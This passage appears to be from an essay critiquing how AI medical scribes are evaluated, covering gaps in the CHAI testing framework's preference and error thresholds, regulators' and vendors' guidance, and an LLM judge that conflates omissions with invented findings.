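The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for ambient scribes recommends measuring preference and fidelity separately. Its recommended target for preference is that clinicians choose AI summaries over clinician-written ones in more than 50% of blinded comparisons. It warns against treating preference as a proxy for correctness or safety, and tells organizations to report correctness, completeness and safety separately. For correctness and completeness, it recommends deciding in advance how much worse AI summaries can acceptably be than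 physicians' summaries, then testing whether they stay within that margin. Longer notes do not automatically count as better, because extra text can make important information harder to find.

These recommendations are sensible, but a tuned model could meet them and still be less faithful than it was before tuning. CHAI's preference and completeness measures compare AI summaries with clinicians' summaries, not with the previous version's, so an update could double the rate of important omissions and still pass. The preference benchmark also sets no minimum number of comparisons. In the emergency department study, physicians chose the AI's sentence 57% of the time, which would meet the benchmark even though the result was consistent with an even split. None of the recommended measures tracks whether a summary keeps the doctor's hedges.

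CHAI also sets few firm limits on errors. It has found no validated threshold for errors that could cause moderate or severe harm, so it advises that drafts have "materially" fewer than 3.0 per case, the average when Anderson and colleagues tested five scribes. A scribe that averaged two per case could arguably qualify. For signed notes, the target is zero known errors of clinical significance, which is easier to meet if a hospital checks less carefully and so finds fewer errors.

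Regulators have done less to settle how companies should test. Biro and colleagues write that without a standard process, health care organizations must rely on vendors' tests or run their own. NHS England advises asking suppliers for their error rates but doesn't specify how to measure them. Suki, itself a vendor, suggests three good questions for buyers to ask any vendor: whether it measures specific kinds of error, whether independent reviewers agree, and whether real testing supports each new release.

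*One note in three* cites a report from the testing program of Britain's medicines regulator, in which an LLM judge evaluated synthetic conclusions to radiology reports. The judge counted omissions as a failure to stay grounded in the source, while radiologists considered them a separate problem. A developer who used that judge to check a tuned model could not tell from the score whether the model had started inventing findings or leaving them out.
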